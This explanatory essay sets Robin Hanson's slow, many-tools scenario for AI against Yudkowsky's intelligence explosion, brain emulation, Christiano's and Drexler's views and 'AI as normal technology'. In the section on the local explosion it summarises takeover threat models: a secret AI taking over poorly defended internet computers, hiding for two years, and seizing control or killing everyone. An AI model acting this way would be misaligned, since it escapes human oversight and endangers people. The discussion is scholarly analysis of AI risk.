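# The slow, gradual scenario for machine intelligence: many separate tools, no unifying theory

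## What does the slow scenario say, and who proposed it?

The slow scenario is a model in which machines take centuries to take over most human work. Thousands of separate tools improve at about the same pace as their fields have in the past, and progress on one kind of work does little for another. Its main author is Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, who developed it while arguing against the idea that one AI project might suddenly improve itself and surpass the rest of the world.

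The dates in this example of such a world are invented, and only the differences between them matter. Software takes over bookkeeping in about forty years, starting with ledgers, then tax returns, and finally the awkward cases that used to need an experienced clerk. Translation takes eighty years, starting with business letters and ending with courtroom interpreting. Self-driving vehicles spread road by road and reach the last mountain villages after a hundred and twenty years. Diagnosis takes two hundred years because each organ and each rare disease needs its own data and program. The engineers who build the translator learn almost nothing that would help the people working on the medical scanner.

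AI in late 2026 does not match this scenario. The strongest systems are general-purpose models, single trained systems that people use for many unrelated tasks. The blogger Zvi reported in *AI #189* that in October OpenAI released solutions to 90 of the top 500 open problems in mathematics, using an average of three hours of computing per problem. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored forecasts against the previous 18 months and found that almost everyone, including AI experts, had expected slower progress.

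### Tasks, tools and lumps

A task is a unit of work that a person or a machine can do, such as translating a letter or finding the fault in a pump. A tool is software or a machine built for one task or a narrow family of tasks, like a tax program or a network that reads chest X-rays. General-purpose models, such as Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which Zvi (2026) lists among the newest in *AI #195*, can do many kinds of tasks. Startups build specialised systems for forecasting world events that now equal or beat the best human forecasters, but Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, estimated that general-purpose models were only about six months behind those systems.

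Human-level AI means AI that can do nearly every task at least as well as people, but definitions vary, and predicted dates vary with them. The technology publication Return asked Hanson and five others when a machine would match or exceed most humans in every intellectual domain. In *When will computers be smarter than humans?*, Hanson tied the great economic effects to a stricter standard, human-level AI that is as cheap to rent as a human worker. A machine could meet Return's definition long before it was that cheap. Elsewhere, Hanson defines an AI scenario as one in which software does almost all jobs and people who still work add little value.

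Lumpiness is the degree to which progress comes from a few large innovations rather than many small ones. In *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), an interview by AI Impacts, a project that studies the future of AI, Hanson explained why lumpiness matters. He supposed that the average estimate for human-level AI is two centuries away. If it depends on one discovery that could come at any time, each year, including the next, has a 1 in 200 chance of bringing it, which is enough to worry about. If it depends on a great many small steps, it almost certainly won't arrive next year and should take about two centuries, perhaps ten percent more or less.

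### The five claims

The slow scenario combines five main claims that Hanson made over more than a decade in essays, interviews and a book.

1. Many special-purpose tools do the work. In the interview with AI Impacts, Hanson said that in industry, in schooling and on the job most of the value of tools lies in the specific ones. He expects intelligence to follow the same pattern, with a large number of not-fully-general parts.
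2. The tools improve at historical rates, the pace each field showed over past decades. Notes from a meeting with a grant-making foundation, Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Robin Hanson* (2016), give the reasoning: unless someone has a specific reason to think AI development different, the record of ordinary software over the past half-century is the benchmark.
3. Gains on different tasks are only weakly correlated. Hanson compared kinds of thinking to industries. Better software gave Google a large advantage in its own industry, but the advantage was small next to the whole world economy, and he expects an insight into one kind of thinking to stay about as local.
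4. No unifying breakthrough arrives, meaning one theory, design or method that raises performance on most tasks at once. Large innovations do occur in Hanson's account. They hold only a small fraction of the total value, he wrote in *An Outside View of AI Control*, an essay on his blog Overcoming Bias, and most of the rest comes from many small contributions.
5. The transition lasts centuries. The same essay puts AI "several centuries away" if nobody finds a way to copy human brains into software.

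The claim about centuries depends on the others. In the invented example above, the four fields finish after 40, 80, 120 and 200 years, an average of 110. Human-level AI needs nearly every task, so it would arrive only when the slowest fields finish, after close to 200 years. The last field finishes so long after the average because each field advances separately, at its own pace. A method that sped up all four fields would bring the final date forward, and so would one that sped up diagnosis alone.

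Any one of these claims could be false while others are true. Cheaper computer chips could advance every field in the same decade without any theory uniting them. AI could remain a collection of separate tools and still progress quickly, if it took over the writing of software and every tool began to improve ten times faster. One model could replace thousands of tools and still improve slowly, if each year's gain required more resources than the last.

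Machine intelligence might still take centuries even after a great discovery. In Hanania's interview *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live*, Hanson gives the example of the steam engine. The ancient Greeks understood that steam exerts a force, but they lacked other things a working engine needs, such as knowledge of materials, and no industrial revolution followed. Evidence that general-purpose models have replaced many tools would therefore badly damage the first claim without settling how long the remaining progress will take, and each of the five claims needs its own test.

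### Where the idea came from

Hanson's caution goes back to a mistake he made in 1983. As a 25-year-old physics graduate student, he read about dramatic AI demonstrations, concluded that machines would soon surpass people at most thinking, and left for Silicon Valley. He now says that similar demonstrations have appeared in every decade since 1950, and that people misjudge how far AI has to go because their own minds feel simpler to them than they are.

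From 1985 to 1993 he worked as an AI researcher, first at Lockheed and then at NASA Ames. In the interview with AI Impacts he recalled that researchers at the time would include a box diagram of their system's architecture in each paper and credit the architecture for the results. He thought the good systems were good mostly because their makers had put a lot of work into filling in the boxes. He has never claimed to have measured this, but he proposed an experiment in which researchers would vary the architecture and the effort separately to see how much each contributes. He said that a large effect of architecture would change his mind.

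Hanson's best-known opponent is Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who shared a blog with him. In 2008 the two debated "foom", a local intelligence explosion in which one AI project improves itself so fast that it overtakes everyone else. Hanson gave this some probability but thought Yudkowsky overrated it. A later book collects their posts and those of colleagues, with contributions from Carl Shulman and James Miller. It includes Hanson's chapter "Emulations Go Foom", so copies of human brains were already part of the argument.

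The figure of centuries dates from 2012, when Hanson returned to a conference on uncertainty in AI and considered what had changed in 21 years. Mathematics had still been suspect in the field in his research days. When he presented a paper on probability at the main international conference in 1991, a questioner asked how it could be AI, since it used maths. By 2012 the mathematical side had won. Even so, in *AI Progress Estimate* Hanson guessed that his corner of the field had covered only 5 to 10 percent of the distance to human level in twenty years, with no noticeable acceleration, and he inferred that at least a century remained. By his estimate, then, the area had adopted a general theory without progressing any faster. This is a rough judgement about the part of AI he knew best, though the few colleagues he asked at the conference roughly agreed.

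In April 2016, Open Philanthropy recorded Hanson's argument about the brain. He argued that the brain appears to contain many modules with different structures, that a single act of thought may use several of them, and that the more modules a system has, the less an improvement to any one of them adds to the whole. This was his main reason for doubting that a few more insights on the scale of deep learning would be enough for human-level AI.

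Hanson's later *An Outside View of AI Control* comes closest to a full description of the slow scenario. It describes a world without an intelligence explosion or brain copies, where peaceful production matters much more than war. Software ends up doing almost all jobs, and most of it does narrow tasks. Hanson expects that jobs, firms, professions and cities could keep something like their present outlines after people stop doing the work, because software tends to take on the structure of the organisations that write it, which programmers call Conway's law.

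By his September 2019 interview with AI Impacts, he was saying that AI was at least a century away, and perhaps several. ChatGPT did not change his view much. He told Hanania that it was "just not almost human" and placed it in a series of bursts of excitement that had come roughly every thirty years since the 1930s.

### Hanson's model and Hanson's forecast

Hanson has not predicted that the world will follow the slow scenario to its end. The essay that describes it excludes brain emulation by assumption. A brain emulation, which he calls an "em", is software that copies a particular human brain closely enough to behave as that person would. In *Q&A with Robin Hanson*, from MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy, he described emulation as one of the long-discussed routes to human-level AI in the next century.

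Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016) combines the slow scenario with emulations. He supposes that cheap emulations will displace people from most jobs "within perhaps a century", and that ordinary AI will by then be less than halfway to human level. The book depends on the slow scenario, because emulated workers are in high demand for a substantial period only while ordinary software cannot do their work. If ordinary AI reached human level first, the emulation economy would have little reason to exist. But emulations that came first would cut the slow scenario short. Their economy might double in size every few weeks, and research that would have taken ordinary human society centuries could take very little calendar time.

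This also explains why his dates seem to disagree. "Several centuries" is his estimate for ordinary AI without emulations. His median date for human-level AI of any kind is about 2150, and he thought emulations were a bit more likely to reach that level first than systems built on large language models. He said this when GPT-3 and DALL-E were in the news. His uncertainty about the date was wide, but he was "pretty sure" it would not fall within thirty years. The rapid progress since then counts against both the forecast and the model, because both depend on ordinary AI progressing slowly, while a failure to scan brains would count against only the forecast.

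Hanson also uses the word "transition" for a change in the economy's growth rate, which is much shorter than the handover of tasks. The critical essay *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes a later summary of his position, in which this transition would start at some time in the next few centuries and last roughly a decade. Afterwards the world economy would double every few months or faster, instead of every fifteen years as it does now. Hanson argues that a typical factory already produces as much value in a few months as it cost to build, but factories cannot make people, who take decades to double in number. Growth stays near its present pace as long as production needs human workers, and it can jump once factories can make substitutes for them.

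## How does it differ from a sudden breakthrough and from other scenarios?

Many forecasts lie between the slow scenario and the local intelligence explosion that Hanson argued against. Readers easily mistake them for one or the other, partly because writers on AI have used "slow" to mean anything from a few years to several centuries.

### The local intelligence explosion

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson breaks the fast scenario into steps. Muehlhauser reproduced the passage in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (2016).

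1. A small team runs one AI system, with resources that are tiny by world standards.
2. The team finds a big innovation in the system's architecture, meaning the overall design of its software, and applies it.
3. The improved AI helps the team find several related innovations quickly.
4. These make the AI better than everyone else in the world put together at stealing resources, at making itself smarter, or at some mix of the two.
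5. The AI's resources grow until it is more powerful than the rest of the world economy, and it takes over.

All this happens within "days to months". Step 4 is the hardest to believe, because the rest of the world also has AIs, innovates and guards against theft. In the 2008 debate, published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), Hanson estimated that an AI would need roughly ten billion times the capacity of one person to take over a world of billions, and that it would start with far less than one person's capacity. He compared the story to the plot of a super-villain comic and argued that anyone who believes it must think that a very powerful set of design ideas is still undiscovered, and that one team could find it first and keep it secret for long enough.

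Yudkowsky's own writing focuses less on speed than on mechanism. In December 2008 he listed his positions without defending them. He held that an AI that reaches a certain point becomes able to improve itself, and that each improvement helps it find the next until it nears the limits of its hardware. He thought this would probably look fast to people, but added that his argument would still hold if it took two years. Hanson answered that if the AI became visible after one year, the world would have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky replied that two years of secrecy was difficult but hardly unheard-of.

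Yudkowsky had described the mechanism a few days earlier in *Hard Takeoff* (2008). An investor who holds one bond and spends the interest gains the same amount every year, so total gains are y = mt. If the investor buys more bonds with the interest, gains compound in proportion to the holding, dy/dt = my. People have so far added to their knowledge with brains that stayed the same, whereas an AI that rewrote its own software would be reinvesting its gains. Yudkowsky concluded that such a process should either peter out or take off, because a gentle climb would require exactly the right rate of diminishing returns.

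A reader correctly objected in the comments on the essay that the equation sets no boundary between slow and fast growth. Ability doubles every 70 years if m is 1 percent a year, and every 70 days if m is 1 percent a day. Yudkowsky's case therefore depends on a judgement about speed. He argued in the comments that, of all the rates at which a machine might improve, only a narrow range would fit a human timescale.

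He also described how a slow process could become a fast one. An AI running on a thousand processors might need fifty years to make its planned changes. It could then take over poorly defended computers on the internet, or rent many legally. Even if 10,000 times the computing power made it only ten times as fast, the fifty years of work would take five, and every later improvement would run on the larger hardware.

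Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, added a second quantity, the delay before a gain can be reinvested. He illustrated it with the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron there produced 1.0006 new ones on average, and the reaction doubled every two minutes. It was that slow only because a small share of neutrons emerge late. If the neutrons released immediately had reached the same ratio on their own, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second. In AI, gains from rewriting code or renting computers can be reinvested quickly, while gains from building chip factories take longer. A gain of 0.1 percent an hour, compounded for a year, is a more than 6,000-fold increase.

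The same report sorts the possibilities by the size of the return on gains in intelligence. In an "intelligence fizzle", each gain leads to a smaller one, AI never becomes worth building for most skilled work, and life goes on much as before for centuries. In an "intelligence combustion", the whole world economy contributes to AI, no single system matters much, and growth speeds up smoothly. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Hanson but noted that Hanson had not confirmed it. Like the fizzle, the slow scenario lasts for centuries, but in Hanson's version software ends up with almost all the jobs.

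Yudkowsky's third case, the explosion, can begin in more ways than Hanson's summary allows. Researchers might make a basic breakthrough, a collection of self-modifying programs might start a cascade by accident, or somebody with money might "throw an unprecedented amount of computing power" at algorithms that scale tolerably well. Only the breakthrough resembles step 2 above. Later in Yudkowsky's scenario, the AI learns to predict protein structures and uses the result to build molecular machines. AlphaFold 2, a specialised system, has since become good enough at predicting these structures to start replacing other methods, and no explosion followed. On this point, history looks more like Hanson's separate tools.

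### Why one project might pull away

Improvement can be fast without being confined to one group. Yudkowsky contrasted human evolution with China's economic growth. Early humans moved further and further ahead of chimpanzees because genetic improvements did not spread between the species. China was growing faster than Australia, at about 8 percent a year compared with 3 percent, because it could cheaply import knowledge that others had produced.

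In Yudkowsky's extreme local takeoff, AI designs are too different to share improvements, a few secretive projects lead, and a lead of seven days grows into a very large one. In the extreme global takeoff, AIs are similar enough to trade improvements, and a system earns more by selling an innovation to thousands of others than by keeping it secret. Projects that fall behind catch up, and nobody has solved 90 percent of an important problem before somebody else has solved 88 percent. Yudkowsky leaned towards the local version, mainly because he expected very large returns. But faster progress among open-source chess programs, which share algorithms, had moved him somewhat towards Hanson's view.

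Hanson's historical test case was Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse. In 1962 Engelbart saw that computers could help people build better computer tools, and he led a skilled team that tried to do this. In 1968 he showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, video conferencing, email and hypertext. He lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team dispersed. Hanson's explanation was that making a tool effective takes a few key insights and also thousands of small ones from a large community of builders and users. Yudkowsky blamed weak recursion, meaning that the team's work did too little to improve its own ability. The case doesn't show which explanation is right, because Engelbart's tools did not alter his engineers' own mental abilities.

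### Brain emulation

An emulation would have general ability, but its engineers would not need to know why a brain's parts add up to thinking. They would have to scan a brain and reproduce how its parts behave, much as a photocopier can duplicate a page in any language. A half-finished copy might do no useful work, but a finished one would have every skill of the person scanned. Machines could then take over bookkeeping, translation and diagnosis at the same time, whereas these take between 40 and 200 years in the invented example above.

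Hanson thinks human workers limit growth, and firms could lift that limit by copying emulated workers as soon as they had bought the computers to run them. In 1998 he estimated that the world economy would then double in between a month and a year. Yudkowsky's report also quotes a 2008 post in which Hanson counted four earlier jumps to faster growth: animal brains about 600 million years ago, humans about 2 million years ago, farming about 10,000 years ago and industry about 200 years ago. These jumps came with little warning, and by analogy he expected the next one to take a few years at most, after which the economy would double in a week to a month.

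Yudkowsky found this too cautious. He argued that more copies of the same minds would matter less than faster or larger minds, and that better-designed minds would matter most. Ten times as many people can't do ten years of work in one year, and no number of chimpanzees can replace a person. Hanson replied that leaving such factors out of a model doesn't mean he thinks they are negligible.

In a comment on Muehlhauser's post, the engineer and author J. Storrs Hall agreed that a foom was unlikely but called the premise of Hanson's book, that emulations would come first, very shaky. He expected ordinary AI to start working and attract money and talent, and the results to attract more money, as happened in aviation after the Wright brothers' demonstrations in Paris.

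### Christiano's "slow takeoff"

In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano contrasted a breakthrough inside a small group with a continuous acceleration spread across the economy. He called the second "slow", though it would feel very quick. By his test, a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. An eight-year doubling likewise comes before a two-year one.

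An economy that doubles in four years grows about 19 percent a year, and one that doubles in one year grows 100 percent, compared with a little under 5 percent today. Even the milder stage of Christiano's slow takeoff, the four-year doubling, would be a boom without precedent in modern history.

He argued that a somewhat worse version of a technology is easier to build than the best version, so someone will build it earlier. A somewhat worse version of an extremely capable AI would also change the world almost as much. He suggested that "merely very powerful" AI might push economic growth to 50 percent a year, and he estimated that the next stage would follow years later, rather than months or decades. He acknowledged that nuclear weapons were a large exception to this pattern.

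Yudkowsky disputed the second part in a published exchange with Christiano (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). He argued that a chimpanzee has most of the machinery of a human brain but far less than a tenth of humans' effect on the planet. Similarly, an hour before the Chicago reactor became self-sustaining, a nearly identical pile of bricks was producing no useful power. He also expected regulation to keep weaker AI out of much of the economy, so output would stay on its usual trend, never reaching 30 percent growth, until an AI strong enough to ignore the rules killed everyone.

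Christiano considered the comparison with chimpanzees the best argument against his view, though a weak one. Evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for the ability to do science or run an economy, but companies do build AI to be useful, so he expects its usefulness to rise more steadily. Yudkowsky answered that this shows only that AI might behave differently, and that small genetic changes once unlocked many abilities together.

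Christiano's test works well for separating an explosion from everything else, but it can't distinguish a takeoff lasting four years from one lasting four centuries, since a world where output speeds up over many generations also counts as slow. A takeoff driven by emulations could count as either fast or slow. If growth rose smoothly from today's rate to a doubling every month within two years, there would be no time for a complete four-year doubling first, so the test would count the takeoff as fast. If the same rise took ten years, the test would count it as slow. Neither case would involve a secret project taking over the world.

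### Drexler's AI services

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, then at the University of Oxford, shared Hanson's view that AI would consist of many separate systems, but not his expectation of slow progress. He described AI as a growing range of services, each performing a bounded task. His example was a translation system that might draw on deep knowledge of law, chemistry and history but would only translate a text and then stop.

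Developing AI is also a set of tasks, such as interpreting what a customer wants, suggesting designs, testing them and upgrading systems already in use. As AI takes over these tasks, better services help build better services. The improvement comes through many stable systems and their human managers, without any program needing to modify itself. Drexler considered this the most direct path to an intelligence explosion. He expected people to keep supplying fundamental ideas for some time, but warned that capabilities might advance "surprisingly rapidly". The services stay separate, but their gains become partly correlated because a better training method or algorithm can improve many of them.

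*Reframing superintelligence LLMs 4 years* compares Drexler's report with large language models four years later. He had imagined specialised systems for specialised work, but a single technology was now translating, summarising, writing code and answering medical questions. He thought his model still described how people use AI, because developers adapt a general model to particular jobs with extra training and instructions. But he conceded that general agents looked easier to build than he had thought. This does little to weaken his scenario, since services can share one model. It weakens Hanson's more, because Hanson's long timescale depends on each field having to make its own progress.

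### AI as normal technology

Two computer scientists, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, also expect a long transition, but for a different reason. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they class AI with electricity and the internet, which changed society enormously over decades. They distinguish inventing methods, such as large language models, from developing products and from adopting those products, and argue that each moves at its own speed.

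Narayanan's slides for the World Bank list what slows each stage. Researchers crowd into the same methods. Products stall when a system that usually works must become one that people can rely on, as happened with self-driving cars. Users then have to learn the product, and safety concerns slow early adoption. Organisations, laws and norms change last.

Factories show how long this can take. When electric power arrived, owners first replaced their steam engines with electric generators and gained little. The large benefits came about forty years later, after engineers had rearranged whole factories around the assembly line and employers had changed how they trained and hired workers.

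In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote at the International Conference on Machine Learning in Seoul, Narayanan (2026) applied the same stages to programming. Models improve rapidly, coding agents turn that ability into products, and programmers are learning to use these agents well. He said the reorganisation of the industry has hardly begun and will take decades. He considers the framework correct "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", and gave AI that improves itself as a possible example. Narayanan and Kapoor are more confident in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, where they argue that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, and that this would remain true even if AI began to improve its own capabilities.

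In Hanson's account, it takes centuries to build machines that can do the work, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect society to take decades to adopt machines that already can. If a program translated as well as the best court interpreter tomorrow, Hanson's timetable would be in doubt, but on Narayanan and Kapoor's, courts would still have to decide whether to trust it. Rapid technical progress therefore counts much more heavily against Hanson's slow scenario than against theirs.

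### The six scenarios side by side

| Scenario | What improves | Are gains correlated? | How long it takes | Warning | Who gains power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow scenario | Thousands of separate tools | Weakly | Centuries | Generations, as one field after another changes | No single group; firms and cities keep much of their present shape |
| Local intelligence explosion | One AI's design, then its hardware | Strongly; one system gains most abilities | Days to months (Hanson's summary); possibly two years (Yudkowsky) | Little or none if the project stays secret | The AI, or whoever set its goals |
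| Brain emulation | Copies of human minds and the computers that run them | Almost completely; all of a person's skills arrive together | Perhaps a century of waiting, then a few years | Little, if it resembles earlier jumps in growth | Probably the owners of copies and computers |
| Christiano's slow takeoff | AI across the whole economy | Enough to speed up total output | Years | Years of extraordinary growth | Many firms and countries, with no decisive lead by default |
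| Drexler's AI services | Bounded services, including those that build AI | Partly, through shared methods | No fixed time; could be fast | Growing automation of AI research | Open; power could be concentrated or dispersed |
| AI as normal technology | Methods quickly, products more slowly, organisations last | Methods may improve together; effects arrive at different times | Decades | Decades, with time to adapt | People and organisations that control AI's use |

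### Gradual and slow, theory and generality

Change is gradual when it comes in small steps and slow when it takes a long time, so it can be gradual and still fast. Alexander's *Davidson on takeoff speeds* compares this to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous, though nobody would want to ski down it. The model he discusses, by Tom Davidson, estimates that AI would need about three years to go from being able to do 20 percent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them. That is an average of a little over two percentage points a month, with no sudden leap.

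Change can also be slow without being gradual. If one decisive discovery took two centuries to arrive, there would be little progress until then, and a great deal within the next few years. Hanson's scenario is both gradual and slow, but the usual terms don't clearly separate the two. AI Impacts notes that the philosopher Nick Bostrom used "slow takeoff" only for changes lasting decades or centuries, and called those lasting months or years "moderate". Christiano's slow takeoff would be moderate on that scale.

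Recent progress looks fairly gradual but not at all slow. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) cites measurements by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, of the longest software tasks that AI can complete half the time, judged by how long the tasks take skilled people. That length has doubled about every seven months since 2019 and every three to four months since 2024, so the yearly increase has gone from roughly threefold to between eightfold and sixteenfold. Williams is sceptical of the most dramatic forecasts, but he argues that the strongest objections to them concern the speed and scale of change, not its direction. A smooth curve on one family of tasks doesn't show that every field is moving, but it does show that progress can be fast without a sudden jump, so the absence of a jump is not enough to support the slow scenario.

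A theory of intelligence would explain why some way of thinking works across many problems, whereas a general system handles many problems whether or not anyone can explain how. An emulation would be general with no theory behind it. Large language models come close to this, since engineers train them on huge collections of text without first working out how each ability arises. In 2021 Yudkowsky called the generality of GPT-3, an early large language model, "weirdly shallow", but accepted that training on ever larger datasets had opened another route into some kinds of thinking. A theory can also arrive without producing a general system. By Hanson's estimate, progress in his area of AI did not speed up when it adopted probability theory.

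In the slow scenario, there is neither a unifying theory nor a single general method. One training recipe that improved most tasks together would therefore contradict it, even if nobody ever understood why the recipe worked.

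## Is intelligence many separate tools or one general ability?

Hanson doubts that any such recipe exists. He thinks "intelligence" is a name for being good at many mental tasks by means of many good mental parts, so there is no one place to improve it. He already held this view in 2008, before large language models existed. In a post that year, he quoted Roger Schank, an AI pioneer who used to tell reporters that machines as smart as people would arrive in his lifetime. Schank had stopped believing this and instead expected "Specialized Intelligences", such as one for the shipping industry that knows every shipping accident that ever happened and why. Hanson wrote that this was close to his own view after nine years of AI research. Arjun Panickssery reprints the post in *Our Future*, a collection of Hanson's essays.

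General-purpose models now do much of what Schank assigned to separate machines, but this weakens some of Hanson's arguments far more than others.

### Many modules, or one way of making them

Hanson's main argument, which he made to Open Philanthropy about the brain, is that a single act of thought may use many modules, so improving one adds little. Suppose a task uses 100 modules, each of which takes 1 percent of the time. Doubling the speed of one module would cut the total time by half a percent. To double the speed of the whole task, researchers would need discoveries that double the speed of every module.

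In *I Still Don't Get Foom* (2014), Hanson guessed that a broadly capable system needs thousands of good modules, and that this is too much innovation to come from one project, even one as large as those that built the first nuclear weapons or rockets. He compared believers in a sudden breakthrough to someone in the year 1000 who has heard that a powerful thing called "industry" is coming and that it involves iron and coal. That person might picture a blacksmith forging an industry and waving it about in the town square, but industry took thousands of inventions in thousands of places.

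Open Philanthropy accepted that a very capable AI might be complicated, but thought that a few insights might let an AI learn quickly how to improve in many areas. In that case, a small set of learning algorithms would have produced the complexity. If an improvement to the procedure that builds the modules makes every module 10 percent faster, the whole task gets 10 percent faster whether there are 100 modules or 10,000. The number of modules therefore hardly matters to an engineer who improves the procedure, though it matters a great deal to one who builds each module by hand.

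Hanson had already argued against this route in his 2014 essay, saying that learning is itself a collection of skills, so a project that wanted to be much better at learning would have to be much better at hundreds of specific kinds of learning. Language models have since provided a counterexample, at least for material that people write down. Developers train one network to predict the next piece of text, and it learns translation, programming and chemistry from that one procedure. They then train it further to make it useful and well behaved, but they don't need a different kind of learning for each subject.

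A subtler version of the argument concerns rare situations. Hanson asked AI Impacts to imagine the brain as a program of 100,000 lines, 100 of which account for 90 percent of the running time. Because a brain runs its parts in parallel, those 100 lines would fill 90 percent of its volume. A scientist could understand all of that tissue and still know almost nothing about the other 99,900 lines, which handle rare situations. Evolution took a long time to find those lines, and Hanson doubted that an easy learning algorithm could rediscover them outside the environment that shaped them.

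Hanson used insects as evidence. He said computers passed the processing power of a cockroach long ago, yet nobody could build a machine that does everything a cockroach does. His interviewers were considering whether neural networks could match a few mental tasks that bees perform. Hanson wanted a broader test, an artificial insect that could survive in a complicated simulated house with food, predators and parasites. He said a narrower challenge would never settle anything, because people would solve it a month later.

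This objection is still serious for machines that must cope with physical surroundings, where nobody has written down most of what can go wrong. It is weaker for office work, because an odd idiom in a court case or an obscure fault in a program is usually documented somewhere, and a model trained on enormous amounts of text will have been trained on many of these rare cases. The written record partly replaces the environment that Hanson thought a learner would need.

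### Cities, toolkits and the letter A

Hanson also argued from organisms, ecosystems, economies and large programs, whose improvement is easier to observe than a brain's. They mostly improve through many small changes. In *Is The City-ularity Near?* (2010) he applied this to New York, where land is worth trillions of dollars mainly because people expect to gain from dealing with the other people there. The Earth's land would divide into about 20,000 squares of the same size. Anyone with a deep theory of cities could design a better New York on one of them, sell the land and use the profits to design something better still. Nobody fears this, Hanson wrote, because nobody believes that a flash of insight will produce such a theory. He thought that minds, like cities, work when a lot of details are right.

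City planners, however, can't build a thousand small cities to find out which street plan works best. AI developers can run similar experiments by training small models, changing one choice at a time and carrying the successful choices over to a large model. Hanson allowed that starting from scratch makes change easier, but only for planners who are sure which changes are good. Experiments give AI developers some of that assurance. Progress might still consist of many small steps, as he expects. But a small improvement to a training procedure affects most of what the resulting model can do, while many improvements to a city, such as a better bakery, affect only a small part of it.

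Hanson claimed that most of the value of tools lies in the specific ones. He added that if each innovation improves some tool by some percentage, most of the gains will also come from specific tools. For example, if one general tool is worth 10 units and 900 specific tools are worth 0.1 each, doubling the value of every tool adds 10 units from the general tool and 90 from the specific ones.

This calculation wrongly assumes that each specific tool needs its own innovation. Most of a library's value lies in its particular books, none of which is worth much by itself, yet a cheaper printing press makes all of them cheaper. A general-purpose model works a little like the press. Developers adapt it to contract review or customer service, and most of the money may well come from those specific products, as Hanson would expect. But when the underlying model improves, many of the products improve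 with it.

Later in 2019, Hanson drew on the history of competing technologies. Asphalt and air conditioning each displaced most of their rivals. Technologies that win so completely tend to come from one or a few key innovations and to share some simple feature. Broad and varied categories don't win this way. For example, technologies that begin with the letter A would not drive out those that begin with G. Mental work covers a very wide range of tasks, and both human minds and computer software vary a great deal. Hanson thought this suggested that human brains could last a long time after computers took over most of the work. He pointed to physical labour, where machines have displaced people steadily for centuries without any general machine taking over everything at once. But he also noted that computer hardware improves fast while human brains hardly improve at all, which might make people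 lose quickly almost everywhere. Brain emulations would run on the same hardware as other software, so he thought they, rather than human brains, were likely to keep many jobs for a long time. Large language models are a further reason to expect a quick change. They share a design and a way of learning, so they are a far more uniform category than software as a whole and in that respect resemble asphalt.

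### The betterness explosion

Hanson's best-known argument on this question is a parody. In *The Betterness Explosion* (2011) he imagined someone discovering the basics of a theory of betterness and using it to become healthier, richer, better organised and harder working, and then to improve the theory itself. After several rounds this person is better at attracting investors, winning elections or designing weapons, and soon owns or rules the world. Hanson asked whether it is therefore very important that the first discoverer be nice.

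Hanson argued that people who fear an intelligence explosion use "intelligence" to mean mental betterness. Most people will find the idea of a general theory of betterness silly, because "better" only describes what people want, and nothing in nature has to correspond to it. In his view, an intelligent person, company or nation has many useful capabilities, and intelligence is not a separate one. Theories that help people improve usually apply to a narrow range of abilities. Hanson did not rule out a general theory, but he wanted clearer signs that one existed before he took the fear seriously.

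The parody is fair as a demand for evidence, but its comparison is weak, because a loose word can cover things that share a cause as well as things that don't. A better haircut and a better weapon have almost nothing in common. But translating a letter, finding a fault in a program and diagnosing an illness all depend on memory, language and learning from examples, so an advance in learning from examples could help with all three. Whether it would is a factual question that the parody can't settle.

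Hanson accepted that if a drug leaves a person barely able to think, taking the drug away improves many mental abilities at once. This exception matters more than he allowed. He restricted it to artificially hobbled minds, and restoring a shared condition does differ from raising it above normal. Ending a power cut helps every shop in the street, but doubling the voltage helps none of them. A human brain is in a similar position, since its volume and energy supply are limited.

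A computer program has no normal level in that sense. Early neural networks had little computing power and data by today's standards, which held them back on nearly every task. Developers fixed this by spending more money, and the networks got better at many unrelated tasks. This history fits Hanson's exception better than his rule.

### How brain code differs from written code

By 2019 Hanson had a more developed theory of what makes brains general. In *How Does Brain Code Differ?* he treats everything that evolution and experience have put into a brain as "code", and compares it with the code that programmers write, using two ideas from software engineering. Modularity means that the parts of a system depend little on one another, so a change to one forces few changes elsewhere. Abstraction means replacing many similar systems with fewer, more general ones.

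A programmer with a new task looks for existing code that nearly fits. If there is none, the programmer writes something new and keeps its links to other code few and simple. Storage is cheap, so programmers don't keep working until the code is perfectly organised. Evolution had little room for new code, because brain tissue uses space and energy and evolution never separated software from hardware. It could add tissue, delete old code or find a more compact way to represent what was already there. Hanson thinks that a very long search for compact representations made the brain's code better integrated and more abstract than software, but less modular.

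This would explain why brains withstand damage well, why nobody can easily cut a small, useful program out of one, and why human brains can do such a wide range of things. It would also explain why written code "rots", becoming more fragile each time programmers adapt it, until they give up and start again.

Hanson's 2019 theory fits awkwardly with the argument about modules. In 2014 and 2016 he stressed how many distinct modules a mind needs, but in 2019 he called the brain less modular than software. Both statements can be true if a "module" is a part with its own job and a "modular" system is one whose parts depend little on each other, because a brain can have many distinct parts that are densely connected. But the 2019 theory undercuts the conclusion that improving one part helps little. Abstraction means that one general part serves many tasks, so improving that part would help with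 many of them. Hanson also wrote that abstract systems make better use of the effort people put into changing them.

He expected brains to keep their advantage on broad, stable and tangled tasks, managing "big pictures" while artificial code managed details. In his essay later that year, he added that for a long time, artificial software would need unrealistically large investments to learn to match brains on the tasks where they excel. Companies have since put very large sums into this kind of learning.

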